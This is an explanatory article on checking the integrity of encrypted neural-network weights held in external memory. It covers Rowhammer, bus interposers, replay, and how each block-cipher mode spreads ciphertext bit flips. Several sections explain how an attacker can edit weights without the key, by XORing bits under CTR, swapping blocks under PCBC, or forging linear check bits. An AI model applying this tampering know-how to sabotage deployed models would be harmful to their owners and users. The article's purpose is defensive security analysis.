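# Integrity verification of neural network weights in encrypted external memory

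## What can alter model weights held in encrypted external memory?

A neural network computes by multiplying its inputs by weights, which are numbers learned in training. The weights of a useful model rarely fit inside the processor that runs it, so they are stored in external memory, meaning separate DRAM or flash chips. Manufacturers commonly encrypt them there because training is expensive and the weights are often trade secrets. Encryption keeps a thief from reading the weights, but it does not detect changes to them, whether deliberate or accidental. To detect changes, the processor performs integrity verification, which tests whether the weights it has decrypted are the ones the model's owner stored.

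Decryption alone does not detect changes to the stored weights. A decryption circuit turns any string of input bits into some string of output bits, and in most integer formats every such output is a valid weight. If the ciphertext (the encrypted bits in memory) has changed, the chip still decrypts it into plaintext (the decrypted weights), multiplies with it and produces an answer, which may be wrong.

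### From training to multiplication

Training usually produces weights in a floating-point format. A common one is BF16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set a power of two, and seven fraction bits (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026, *RangeGuard*). To save memory and energy, developers often quantize the finished model by replacing each weight with a small integer and storing a shared scale factor, which is the value of one integer step. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.05 becomes the integer 5.

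Signed 8-bit integers normally use two's complement, in which the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. If the top bit flips, the pattern becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. With a scale of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. If the chip multiplies the stored integer by an input of 40, the product is −4,920 instead of 200, and the chip adds it to the running total like any other product.

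Flipping one bit changes an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, but it can change a floating-point value far more. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a BF16 value turns 0.5 into 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the weights and intermediate results of several models, with 100 trials at each error rate. At one wrong bit in a billion, the image classifier ResNet-50 kept essentially all its accuracy, while the language model Llama-3.1-8B fell to the level of guessing in every trial. The researchers suggest that the architecture of language models may be the cause, but size probably explains much of the difference. At that error rate, Llama's eight billion weights contain roughly 130 wrong bits, while ResNet-50's 25 million or so contain less than one on average.

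After quantization, the owner encrypts the weights and writes the ciphertext to external memory. *Towards the Integration of Reliability and Security Mechanisms* (Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple version, in which flash memory stores the encrypted weights and a hardware module between the memory and the processor decrypts them as they stream past. The designer may wire the key into the module's logic. Other devices hold the model in DRAM during use. The smart-card accelerator in *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues) reads encrypted 8-bit weights from DRAM and decrypts them on the chip. In both designs, the plaintext weights exist only past the decryption circuit, in a small buffer that feeds the multipliers.

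Designers of encrypted-memory systems trust the chip, its key and its on-chip memory. In *SILK*, a scheme for checking the weights of language models, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trust the arithmetic units, the buffers and the hardware that holds the keys, but not external memory, its controllers or the wiring in between. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe nearly the same boundary for AMD's server processors, except that the memory controller is on the processor die and is therefore trusted. No check on memory contents can protect against an attacker who extracts the key or disturbs the arithmetic inside the chip. Nor can such checks guarantee availability, since whoever controls the power supply can switch the machine off.

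### Ciphers, codes and tags

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. On longer strings, XOR works bit by bit, and XORing a string twice with the same second string restores the original.

A block cipher uses a key, which is a secret string of bits, to reversibly scramble a fixed number of bits, called the cipher block. AES, the most widely used block cipher, scrambles 128 bits at a time, and CRAFT, the lighter cipher in Maji and colleagues' accelerator, scrambles 64. The scrambling looks random to anyone without the key. Each output bit depends on every input bit, so one wrong input bit corrupts the whole output block.

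A block cipher encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, and a mode of operation is the rule for applying it to longer data, such as a model's weights. Depending on the mode, altering one ciphertext bit can alter a single plaintext bit or corrupt a whole block or more. In *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a review for the US standards institute NIST, Mouha and Dworkin (2023) found that many people on online forums wrongly claimed that damaged ciphertext always leaves the plaintext largely unrecoverable. They also warn against relying on the five basic encryption modes to detect tampering, and call for a separate cryptographic integrity mechanism alongside them.

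Check bits are redundant bits that a system computes from data, stores, and later recomputes and compares. The simplest is a parity bit, which makes the total number of ones in a word even. The number 5 has two ones in binary, so its parity bit is 0. The check detects a single flipped bit because the total becomes odd, but it misses two flips because the total stays even.

The minimum distance of a code is the smallest number of bits in which two of its valid words differ. A code with minimum distance *d* detects every pattern of up to *d* − 1 wrong bits, because fewer than *d* flips cannot turn one valid word into another. A single parity bit gives a minimum distance of 2, which guarantees detection of any single wrong bit but not of every two-bit error.

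An error-correcting code (ECC) has enough check bits to locate and repair a limited number of wrong bits. Memory usually uses a code known as SECDED, which has a minimum distance of 4, so it corrects any one wrong bit in a word and detects any two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the version used on NVIDIA's workstation graphics processors (GPUs) from earlier analyses, with one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Three wrong bits in such a word can look like one wrong bit in a different word, in which case the decoder changes a correct bit and reports a successful repair.

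The rules for parity and ECC are public, so anyone who can rewrite both the data and the check bits in unencrypted form can make them match. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by computing a short tag from the data and a secret key. Nobody without the key can feasibly produce the right tag for altered data. NIST's *Block Cipher Modes* (2017) lists two approved MACs built from a block cipher, CMAC and GMAC.

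### Random faults

Four sources can alter stored weights, each stronger than the last. The weakest is accidental faults, which occur when charge leaks from memory cells, radiation strikes them, flash wears out with age, or connections inside stacked memory chips fail.

The rate of memory errors depends heavily on the type of memory. Ko and colleagues compare two field studies, in which ByteDance recorded 0.07 errors per device per month in ordinary DDR4 server memory and Huawei recorded a mean of 35 in HBM2, a stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. The machines and workloads differed, so the ratio of about 500 is only a rough guide. Newer stacked memory corrects many errors internally, but not all of them. Over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 72 unexpected interruptions that it attributed to uncorrectable memory errors, an average of one every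 18 hours.

Random faults strike weights regardless of their importance, but they do cluster. A single defective driver circuit in HBM3 stacked memory can corrupt 32 bits in one access, far more than SECDED can handle. A designer who assumes isolated single-bit errors will overestimate the protection that a small error-correcting code gives, even without an attacker.

### Disturbing bits from outside

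The second source is an attacker who can make some bits flip but cannot choose the value written. Rowhammer is the best-known technique. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Reading any part of a row activates the whole row, and each activation drains a little charge from the rows beside it. This is normally harmless because the memory refreshes every row periodically, typically at least once every 32 milliseconds. But an attacker who activates one row enough times between refreshes can drain a neighbouring row until a bit flips. The attacker does not need permission to write to that neighbouring row, only the ability to read nearby memory very often.

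The number of activations required to flip a bit has fallen as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests that found a minimum of 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for the low-power LPDDR4. The paper's own program achieved nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. Memory makers have responded with circuits that track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a few rows at once, so attackers also access decoy rows until the circuit loses track of the row used in the attack.

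GPUHammer was the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. It produced eight bit flips across four memory banks, and NVIDIA recommended switching on ECC. A year later, in GPUThor, Lin and colleagues hammered the rows next to the target harder than the decoy rows and obtained between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models with ECC off. These included 387 pairs and two triples of flips, each within a single 16-byte word. SECDED can detect the pairs but not correct them, and it can miss the triples altogether. With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on an A6000.

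The attacker is still limited, because weak cells arise by chance in manufacturing and the attacker must find them, then steer the victim's data onto them. *ModelShield*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, adds that each cell can flip only from 1 to 0 or only from 0 to 1, and that all cells in a row flip in the same direction. It uses this to defend a low-overhead design that stores an ordinary hash (a short fingerprint that anyone can compute without a key) in the same memory as the weights. To make a false hash match, an attacker would need flips in both directions within one row. This argument is sound for this attack, but it depends entirely on the attack's physics.

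Electromagnetic pulses belong in the same class. Maji and colleagues placed a four-millimetre-wide probe over a chip that recognises thumbprints and disturbed the model's data on its way into the chip, causing misclassifications on the unprotected version. They assume an attacker who has studied the device at length and knows where and when to fire, which is realistic for a smart card that anyone can buy. A pulse may corrupt the data in transit but leave the stored ciphertext intact, in which case a second read returns the correct weights.

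### Writing and restoring ciphertext

A stronger attacker, which may be malicious system software or a device wired to the memory bus, can write any ciphertext to any address. Without the key, the attacker cannot simply encrypt new weights, but can still ruin a model by writing random bits, which decrypt to random weights. The attacker can also move valid ciphertext to another address (relocation), for example by swapping two layers of a network. The legitimate owner produced all of this ciphertext, so an authenticity check will pass unless it also takes the address into account.

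Asad and colleagues describe an attack that leaves the stored bits unchanged. On a cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, controls the tables that map a customer's addresses to physical memory. It can edit these tables so that an address returns the wrong ciphertext, and encryption alone does not prevent this. An attacker with this level of access can also defeat ModelShield's stored hash by computing a matching hash and writing it directly.

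The strongest attacker can also record ciphertext and replay it, which means restoring ciphertext that was valid at the same address at an earlier time. If the old tag was stored beside the old data, the attacker can restore both, and they will still match. Replay achieves nothing against a model that never changes, because the old ciphertext is identical to the current ciphertext. It becomes dangerous once the owner issues an update under the same key. Restoring all the old ciphertext brings back the old weights, perhaps with a flaw that the update removed, while restoring only part of it leaves an untested mixture of old and new layers.

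In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, a small circuit that sits between processor and memory and costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The circuit can be switched to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which the researchers say permits "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It works against DDR4 systems that use Intel's and AMD's memory protection. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design excludes physical attacks of this sort from its guarantees and relies on whoever hosts the machine to prevent them. That position is defensible for a guarded data centre, but much less so for a camera or a car, where the attacker may own the device.

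### Checking at load time and at run time

Many systems check a model once, when they load it. The publisher hashes the model file and signs the hash with a private key. The device recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the matching public key. This establishes that the file was authentic when it was checked, but the device does not detect changes made to the weights between the check and their use. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

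Neural networks keep using their weights long after the weights are checked. A language model too large for on-chip memory has to fetch its weights from external memory again for each step of text generation, and a server may run for weeks after loading the model. If Rowhammer flips a bit in the weights ten minutes after a successful signature check, the flip will affect every answer until the weights are reloaded. This gap between checking and use is the starting point for Qi and colleagues' work.

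The obvious remedy is to repeat the full check for every answer, but this is slow. When Guo and colleagues hashed all the weights of the image classifier VGG-11 with SHA-256, the hashing took 164 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the classification itself. Their faster version runs after the computation and before the result is released. That order is safe only if an attacker cannot restore the original bits before the check, so it works against Rowhammer but not against an attacker with write access. A chip that verifies the weights in DRAM and then reads them again for the multiplication has the same problem, because the check has to cover the copy that the chip uses.

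Detection also has to take effect before corrupted data can be used. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues found that after ECC detects an uncorrectable error, the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to stop the running programs. They used the corrupted data during that time to take control of the system. Qi and colleagues' design avoids this problem by letting the chip start computing after a preliminary check but keeping every result on the chip until the full check has passed.

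## What happens to the weights when their ciphertext changes?

The mode of operation determines how far the damage from one flipped ciphertext bit spreads. The table gives the decryption equation for six modes and the effect of flipping one bit in the ciphertext block Cₙ. Pₙ is the corresponding plaintext block, E is the block cipher's encryption function under the secret key, D is its inverse, and ⊕ is XOR.

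| Mode | Decryption | Plaintext bits that change |
|---|---|---|
| CTR | Pₙ = Cₙ ⊕ E(Tₙ) | the same bit of Pₙ |
| OFB | Pₙ = Cₙ ⊕ Oₙ, with Oₙ = E(Oₙ₋₁) | the same bit of Pₙ |
| CBC | Pₙ = D(Cₙ) ⊕ Cₙ₋₁ | about half of Pₙ, and one bit of Pₙ₊₁ |
| CFB | Pₙ = Cₙ ⊕ E(Cₙ₋₁) | one bit of Pₙ, and about half of Pₙ₊₁ |
| XTS | Pₙ = D(Cₙ ⊕ Aₙ) ⊕ Aₙ | about half of Pₙ |
| PCBC | Pₙ = D(Cₙ) ⊕ Cₙ₋₁ ⊕ Pₙ₋₁ | about half of Pₙ and of every later block |

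### CTR and OFB

To decrypt in counter mode (CTR), the chip encrypts a counter value Tₙ, which never repeats under the same key, and XORs the result, E(Tₙ), with the ciphertext Cₙ. Because E(Tₙ) does not depend on the ciphertext, flipping bit 17 of Cₙ flips only bit 17 of the plaintext Pₙ. Output feedback (OFB) is also a non-spreading mode, because it produces its random-looking bits Oₙ by repeatedly encrypting a starting block, the initialization vector, without using the ciphertext.

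An attacker who can write to memory can use this property to edit weights without the key. Suppose the attacker knows that a weight is 5 (00000101), perhaps because the owner encrypted a copy of a public model. The attacker can change it to −5 (11111011) by XORing the ciphertext byte with 11111110, which has a one wherever the two numbers differ. An attacker who does not know the weight can still shift it by 128 steps by flipping its top bit.

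In CTR mode, an attacker who changes the counter instead of the ciphertext can't choose which bits of the weights flip. The wrong counter gives the block cipher a different input, so each bit of the decrypted block is wrong with a probability of one half (Dworkin, 2001, NIST's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*).

Santriaji, Algary and colleagues (2023), in *Work in Progress*, measured which bit flips reduce accuracy most under counter mode. In a network of 34,720 weights that classifies handwritten digits, they picked a bit position and flipped that bit in a randomly chosen 32-bit floating-point weight, repeating the test over 1,000 times. Flipping the top exponent bit could cut accuracy from 98% to 16.5%. Flipping the sign bit or either of two lower exponent bits could bring it below 80%, and flipping any other bit reduced it by at most 5%.

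The number format offers a simple explanation for why flipping any of the four exponent bits just below the top one did so little harm. A weight whose size is between 1/128 and 2 already has ones in those four positions, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight by a factor of at least 256. This practically deletes the weight, and a network of 34,720 weights can usually work without one. The researchers were surprised by the result and instead attributed it to the network's activation function (the nonlinear step after each layer).

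### CBC, CFB and XTS

In cipher block chaining (CBC), flipping one bit of the ciphertext block Cₙ corrupts about half of the 128 bits in the decrypted block Pₙ, because the decryption function D scrambles the whole block. It also flips the bit in the same position in the next block, because Pₙ₊₁ = D(Cₙ₊₁) ⊕ Cₙ. Later blocks are unaffected because their decryption doesn't use Cₙ.

An attacker can flip a chosen bit in one CBC plaintext block, but doing so randomises the block before it. The first block has no previous block, so CBC uses the initialization vector instead. Dworkin warns that flipping a bit of this vector flips the same bit of the first plaintext block and changes nothing else.

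Cipher feedback (CFB) reverses the order of the damage. Flipping a bit in Cₙ flips the corresponding bit in Pₙ and randomises Pₙ₊₁, because decrypting Pₙ₊₁ uses E(Cₙ). No block follows the last one, so an attacker can flip chosen bits there without randomising any other block, as under CTR.

XTS was designed for disks but is also used to encrypt memory. The chip computes the secret mask Aₙ in its equation from the block's address, using a second key. Flipping a bit in Cₙ changes the input of D and randomises Pₙ. Other blocks don't change because their equations don't contain Cₙ, as Mouha (2023) also shows in slides comparing the modes. Because the mask depends on the address, a ciphertext block copied to a different address decrypts to random bits.

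### PCBC

Propagating cipher block chaining (PCBC) adds one term to CBC, the previous plaintext block, so every error carries forward to the end of the data.

Suppose a bit flip changes Cₙ by the pattern X, which contains a single 1, and this changes Pₙ by a random-looking pattern R. The equation for Pₙ₊₁ contains both Cₙ and Pₙ, so Pₙ₊₁ changes by X ⊕ R. The equation for Pₙ₊₂ contains the intact Cₙ₊₁ and the wrong Pₙ₊₁, so Pₙ₊₂ also changes by X ⊕ R. The same happens to every later block, so they are all wrong in the same bit positions. A single flip near the start of a model therefore damages nearly all of its weights.

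### A block of sixteen integers

An AES block can hold sixteen 8-bit weights. If the first weight is 5 and the top bit of the first ciphertext byte flips, then under CTR that weight becomes −123 and the other fifteen keep their values. Under XTS, all sixteen become random integers between −128 and 127, and each has a 1 in 256 chance of landing on its old value.

If the chip multiplies each of these weights by an input of 10 and adds the products, the CTR flip changes the sum by 1,280, and the XTS flip typically changes it by about 3,000. The top bit is the worst case for CTR, and a flip in a random position changes a weight by only 32 steps on average. XTS makes an accidental fault more damaging, but it prevents an attacker from choosing the new weights.

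These random integers are all valid weights, although some quantization software leaves −128 unused to keep the range symmetric. With such software, about 6% of random sixteen-weight blocks contain an invalid −128.

### Illegal floating-point values

Floating-point formats reserve some bit patterns for infinity and NaN ("not a number"). In BF16, a value whose eight exponent bits are all ones is infinity if its fraction bits are all zero, and NaN otherwise. NaN normally results from a meaningless operation, such as subtracting infinity from infinity. A properly trained model contains neither, so a program can raise an alarm if it finds one in the weights, and this check needs no extra memory.

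An AES block holds eight BF16 weights. If a bit flip in the ciphertext under XTS randomises the block, each weight has a 1 in 256 chance of an exponent of all ones, which encodes infinity or NaN. The probability that at least one of the eight weights is infinity or NaN is 1 − (255/256)^8, or about 3%, so a test for these values would miss the other 97% of corrupted blocks. Most of the missed blocks are very harmful. More than 99% of random blocks contain at least one weight with a magnitude of 128 or more, while most trained weights are well below 1. A test for implausibly large weights would therefore catch far more random blocks.

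Under CTR, a single bit flip produces NaN or infinity only if the exponent already has seven ones. Among weights of plausible size, only those between 1 and 2 have such an exponent, 01111111. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.5 into NaN but turns 0.5 into a very large but finite number.

### The Politecnico di Torino experiments

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Politecnico di Torino and several French laboratories tested whether memory encryption could also detect natural faults. They reasoned that an encryption mode that spreads an error makes it easier to notice.

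Encrypting program code can make memory faults easier to detect. In *Evaluating the Code Encryption Effects on Memory Fault Resilience*, Cantoro, Deligiannis and colleagues (2020) flipped single bits in three programs for a small 32-bit processor and counted a crash or a timeout as detection. On average, 30% of the flips were detected without encryption, and 88% with AES in modes that garble a whole block. A garbled block covers four instructions, and a random 32-bit pattern is often not a valid instruction, which makes the processor stop with an error.

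Weights have no such safeguard. Cantoro, Deligiannis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Data Encryption Effects on the Resilience of an Artificial Neural Network*, ran the same kind of test on a network of 283 weights that sorts points in a plane into three classes. They encrypted the weights, flipped one ciphertext bit, decrypted the result and compared the network's answers with those of the undamaged network. At first, they detected errors only by checking for a NaN. The table shows how often a single flip changed the answers without producing a NaN.

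| Encryption | Undetected changes in the answers | Detected by NaN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.3% |
| CTR | 21.8% | 0% |
| OFB | 22% | 0.6% |
| CBC | 98% | 0.4% |
| CFB | 97.4% | 0% |
| PCBC | 92.8% | 0.8% |

Under CTR and OFB, changing the ciphertext has the same effect as changing unencrypted weights, as expected from their equations. CBC and CFB quadruple the number of undetected misclassifications. A misclassification here is any change in the network's answer, so the count does not measure how many inputs the damaged network got wrong.

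CBC and CFB did so badly because of the format of the weights. Each weight was a 64-bit floating-point number with eleven exponent bits, so a randomised block contained two weights with random exponents. Such a weight is usually either enormous or practically zero, and a network with only 283 weights can tolerate few of them. Eleven exponent bits also make the NaN alarm much less sensitive than in BF16, because a random block triggers it only about one time in a thousand.

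Deligiannis and colleagues repeated these tests in their 2021 journal article and added a larger network, a variant of the handwritten-digit classifier LeNet-5 with 3,275,104 weights. Each experiment consisted of 3,454 random injections for the small network or 4,145 for the larger one, which gave a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Each injection flipped 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 500 bits, and every bit was equally likely to flip. The researchers aimed to model natural faults, not attacks, and they did not test XTS.

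On LeNet-5, CTR and OFB again made no notable difference, while CBC and CFB again led to many undetected misclassifications. When an injection flipped ten or more bits under CBC, CFB or PCBC, it almost always either changed the network's answers or set off an alarm.

Under PCBC, the NaN alarm detected 75.5% of single faults in LeNet-5, compared with 0.8% in the earlier test on the smaller network. Deligiannis and colleagues suggest that LeNet-5's larger size is the cause. PCBC corrupts all the weights after the fault, some of them become very large, and repeated multiplication and addition push the results to infinity and then to NaN. This explanation is plausible, although the article overstates the number of AES blocks in LeNet-5. It gives 6,550,208, or two blocks per weight, but each block holds several weights. The software framework behind this network uses 32-bit weights, so the correct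 number is 818,776.

CBC and CFB also produced NaN more often in LeNet-5 when many bits flipped. A random block of four 32-bit weights has about a 1.6% chance of containing infinity or NaN. A hundred flips in a network this large almost always fall in different blocks, so the chance that at least one block contains such a value is about 79%.

In the small network, by contrast, CTR and OFB produced NaN more often than the spreading modes, probably because flipping a single bit can turn any weight between 1 and 2 into NaN, while a fully random 64-bit weight has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being NaN. NaN detection depends on the number format, the size of the network and the values of its weights, so it is a poor basis for a guarantee.

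The journal article is the better source for this work because the two-page conference summary accidentally swaps the two categories. *Improving the Fault Resilience of Neural Network Applications Through Security Mechanisms* (Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues, 2022) lists CTR and OFB as the spreading modes and CBC, CFB and PCBC as the non-spreading modes.

### Padding as check bits

The researchers then added an error check that made PCBC look excellent. Modes such as CBC and PCBC can encrypt only whole blocks, so the encryption software fills the last block with extra bytes, called padding. A common rule, PKCS #7, adds *n* bytes that each have the value *n*. The small network's 283 weights take up 2,264 bytes, which is 141 full 16-byte blocks and 8 bytes, so the software adds 8 bytes with the value 8. If the weights fill the last block exactly, it adds a whole block of 16 bytes with the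 value 16.

After decryption, the chip reads the last byte, which gives the number of bytes to remove. It can also check that the other padding bytes have the same value. The padding therefore acts as check bits that follow a public rule, and the software encrypts them together with the weights. How well this approach works in general depends on more than the encryption mode.

Under PCBC, a flip anywhere in the ciphertext garbles the last block and therefore the padding. With the padding test on, Deligiannis and colleagues detected 99.4% of single faults in the small network and 99.9% in LeNet-5. For 10 to 500 flipped bits, the detection rate was close to 100% in both networks.

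These rates match what the padding rule predicts. A random last block has valid padding if it ends in a byte with the value 1, which happens one time in 256. Longer valid paddings, such as two bytes with the value 2 or three with the value 3, are so rare that they barely change the total. The padding test should therefore detect about 99.6% of faults, and the small network's 99.4% is within sampling error of that. In LeNet-5, the NaN alarm catches about three-quarters of the faults that the padding test misses, which brings the expected rate to 99.9%.

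A stricter test would work much better with no added overhead. The device normally knows the size of its model, so it can require exactly eight bytes with the value 8 instead of accepting any valid padding. A random block would pass this test with a probability of only 2^-64.

A different padding rule could also make the test worthless. Dworkin gives the example of adding a single 1 bit and then as many 0 bits as the block needs. Every block except the all-zero block ends in a 1 followed by zero or more 0s, so a program that accepts any padding of this form would accept practically every corrupted block. PCBC only carries the damage to the end, and a program must check for known values there to detect it.

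Under CBC or CFB, a flip affects the padding only if it occurs in one of the last two blocks. Cantoro and colleagues found that in the small network, which has 142 blocks, the two alarms together detected 1.2% of single faults under CBC and 1.8% under CFB. In a model with millions of blocks, the padding test would detect almost no additional faults under these modes.

PCBC with padding detects errors at the same rate in larger networks, because the errors reach the end no matter how long the data are. Deligiannis and colleagues therefore expect it to work just as well for these networks, but the method becomes impractical as models grow. To decrypt a weight in the middle of the model, the chip must first decrypt everything before it, and it detects a fault only after the last block. By then, a language model would have finished most of the computation for its next word. One flipped bit also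 corrupts all the weights after it, which makes them harder to repair.

### Exchanging blocks under PCBC

PCBC was used in Kerberos version 4, a system developed at MIT for proving identity over a network, long before it was used with neural networks. The Kerberos designers wanted to encrypt a message and check its integrity in a single pass because they thought a separate checksum would be too slow in software, as Kohl (1990) explains in *The use of Encryption in Kerberos for Network Authentication*. They relied on PCBC to carry any error to the end of the message, where the receiver would find unexpected content. The padding test for weights works in the same way.

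This approach fails against an attacker who swaps blocks. In *encryption question*, a message to the Kerberos mailing list, Anderson (1988) reported swapping two ciphertext blocks and finding that all later blocks still decrypted correctly.

The reason becomes clear if both sides of the PCBC equation are XORed with Cₙ:

Pₙ ⊕ Cₙ = [D(Cₙ) ⊕ Cₙ] ⊕ [Pₙ₋₁ ⊕ Cₙ₋₁]

The left side is the value that each block passes to the next. It equals the value received from the previous block XORed with D(Cₙ) ⊕ Cₙ, which depends only on the block itself. The passed value is therefore a running XOR of these terms, and their order doesn't affect the result. If an attacker swaps two adjacent blocks, both decrypt to garbage, but the value passed on after them is unchanged, so every later block, including the padding, decrypts correctly.

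XORing the block number into the calculation, a fix Anderson asked about, would not solve the problem, because the block numbers also give the same total after a swap.

For a model with 8-bit weights, swapping two adjacent blocks before the last one replaces 32 weights with random numbers. The padding test never detects this, and neither does the stricter test for exact padding bytes. If the padding has a block to itself, as in LeNet-5, an attacker can swap the first block of weights with the last, which garbles every weight in the model and leaves the padding intact. A NaN might still reveal the attack if the weights are floating-point, but nothing would reveal it if they are integers.

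Natural faults almost never swap two whole blocks, so this weakness does not undermine the detection rates measured in Turin. But it rules out PCBC with padding as a defence against anyone who can write to the memory. Kohl reports that the Kerberos developers decided to replace PCBC in version 5 with CBC and a separate checksum.

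## Should check bits be computed before or after encryption?

In code-then-encrypt, the owner computes check bits from the weights and encrypts both together, and the chip tests the check bits after decryption. The padding test that Deligiannis and colleagues used with PCBC works this way. In encrypt-then-code, the owner encrypts the weights and computes the check bits from the ciphertext, and the chip tests them before decryption. Ordinary memory ECC works this way if the processor encrypts data before its memory controller adds the check bits.

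The better order depends on what decryption does to an altered ciphertext. If the cipher scrambles whole blocks, even simple parity bits become a useful defence against tampering when they are encrypted with the data. CTR and OFB modes XOR the data with a keystream, a string of random-looking bits that does not depend on the data. Under these modes, encrypting the check bits adds little or no protection.

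### Check bits inside a block cipher

The cryptographer Mihir Bellare points out in lecture slides that a scheme cannot provide integrity if its decryption never rejects anything. Check bits make most possible plaintexts invalid, so the chip can reject them.

Suppose a toy cipher has 4-bit blocks, each holding three data bits and one parity bit. Of the 16 possible plaintexts, 8 have the correct parity. The cipher pairs each ciphertext with a different plaintext in a way that looks random without the key. If an attacker changes the ciphertext, the chip decrypts it to one of the 15 other plaintexts, all equally likely. Seven of those have the correct parity, so the change passes the parity check with probability 7/15, or about 47%.

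The same count works for any size. A block of *n* bits, *r* of them check bits, has 2^(n−r) valid plaintexts out of 2^n. Leaving out the original plaintext gives the miss probability, which is the chance that an altered block passes the check:

(2^(n−r) − 1) / (2^n − 1)

The probability of passing the check is always slightly less than 2^−r, and for a 128-bit block the difference is negligible. This probability does not depend on how many ciphertext bits were flipped, because one flip and a hundred flips both produce a random plaintext.

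Suppose an AES block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, with seven bits of the weight and one parity bit in each byte. With *n* = 128 and *r* = 16, the miss probability is about 2^−16, or 1 in 65,536. Without encryption, an attacker who flips two bits of the same weight always passes the parity test. Maji and colleagues encrypt parity bits together with the weights in this way on their smart-card chip.

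If an attacker alters several blocks, each altered block must pass its own test. Two altered blocks both pass about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so changes to many blocks are easier to detect than a change to a single block.

A 1 in 65,536 chance of missing an error is usually good enough for accidental faults. But an attacker with write access can keep trying, and needs 65,536 attempts on average to get one altered block accepted. The attacker cannot choose the accepted weights, which are random, but sixteen random weights in a sensitive layer may do real damage. A device that stops at the first failed check allows only one attempt, while one that rereads the block and carries on needs many more check bits.

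The formula does not cover relocation under a cipher that ignores the address, or replay, which always passes because the old check bits are still correct.

### Check bits outside the encryption

An outer code, computed from the ciphertext, detects small accidental errors better than inner parity bits do. With 16 check bits for each 128-bit block, the outer code can be a BCH code, a standard type of error-correcting code, with a minimum distance of 5. If the chip uses it only for detection, it catches every error of up to four flipped bits, including flips in the check bits themselves. The inner parity bits miss one in 65,536 errors, even when only a single bit of ciphertext flips, because decryption turns that flip into random data before the chip checks the parity.

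The memory controller can also check the outer code without the key and before decryption, and the code can correct errors as well as detect them.

The weakness of computing check bits after encryption is that the rule is public, so anyone who can write to the memory can compute check bits for any ciphertext. Malicious software may not need to compute them itself, because a controller with ECC automatically computes matching check bits for whatever the software writes.

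A Rowhammer attacker cannot write check bits directly, but can try to flip bits so that one codeword (a valid word of the code) becomes another, which passes the test. With a minimum distance of 5, this takes at least five flips in particular positions, which is difficult when the attacker depends on cells that happen to be weak.

The table compares the two arrangements for a change to one block. It assumes AES or XTS encryption for the inner code.

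| Change to the stored block | Inner code, 16 parity bits | Outer code, 16 check bits, distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One to four flipped bits | missed 1 time in 65,536 | always detected |
| Random new contents | missed 1 time in 65,536 | missed about 1 time in 65,536 |
| Flips that lead to another codeword | missed 1 time in 65,536 | always missed |
| New ciphertext with recomputed check bits | missed 1 time in 65,536 | always missed |
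| Old contents restored in full | always missed | always missed |

Computing check bits after encryption (an outer code) is at least as good as computing them before encryption (an inner code) in every case that matters if the only errors are natural faults, but the inner code is better if an attacker can choose the errors.

### Check bits under CTR

The advantage of an inner code disappears under CTR. If an attacker XORs the encrypted weights and check bits with a pattern *e*, the decrypted weights and check bits change by exactly *e*.

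Most codes used in memory, including parity, SECDED and BCH codes, are linear, meaning that the XOR of any two codewords is also a codeword. The original plaintext *P*, with its check bits, is a codeword, so the altered plaintext *P* ⊕ *e* is a codeword if *e* is one. The converse also holds, because XORing *P* ⊕ *e* with *P* gives *e*. A linear code under CTR therefore fails to detect a change exactly when *e* is a codeword, which is the same condition as for unencrypted weights.

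For example, suppose the weight 5 is stored as 00000101 with a separate parity bit of 0. The attacker flips the parity bit and the top bit of the weight. After decryption, the chip reads the weight as 10000101, or −123, and the parity bit as 1. The weight now has three ones, so a parity bit of 1 is correct and the test passes. The attacker did not need to know the key or the weight's value.

CTR mode doesn't spread errors, so a code applied before encryption still detects every natural fault smaller than its minimum distance and can correct errors in the usual way. With a linear code under CTR, the order of encoding and encryption therefore doesn't affect protection against faults. It doesn't affect protection against attackers either, which is poor either way.

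A nonlinear check, such as a SHA-256 hash, helps only if the weights are secret. An attacker who doesn't know them cannot work out how the hash will change. But many devices run public models, or models that differ from a public one in only a few layers. If the attacker knows the weights, they can compute the old and new hashes and XOR the difference into the encrypted hash.

### The Wi-Fi case

The designers of WEP, the first Wi-Fi encryption standard, made this mistake, although one of the standard's stated aims was to prevent tampering. A WEP device computed a 32-bit checksum (CRC-32), appended it to the message and encrypted both with RC4, a cipher that produces a keystream. The receiver decrypted both, recomputed the checksum from the message and compared it with the one received.

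Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), showed that the encrypted checksum did not prevent tampering. CRC-32 is linear, so the checksum of *M* ⊕ Δ is the checksum of *M* XORed with the checksum of Δ. The version used in practice also adds fixed constants, but an attacker can easily allow for them. To change an unknown message by Δ, the attacker XORs Δ into the encrypted message and the checksum of Δ into the encrypted checksum. The receiver finds a matching checksum and accepts the new message.

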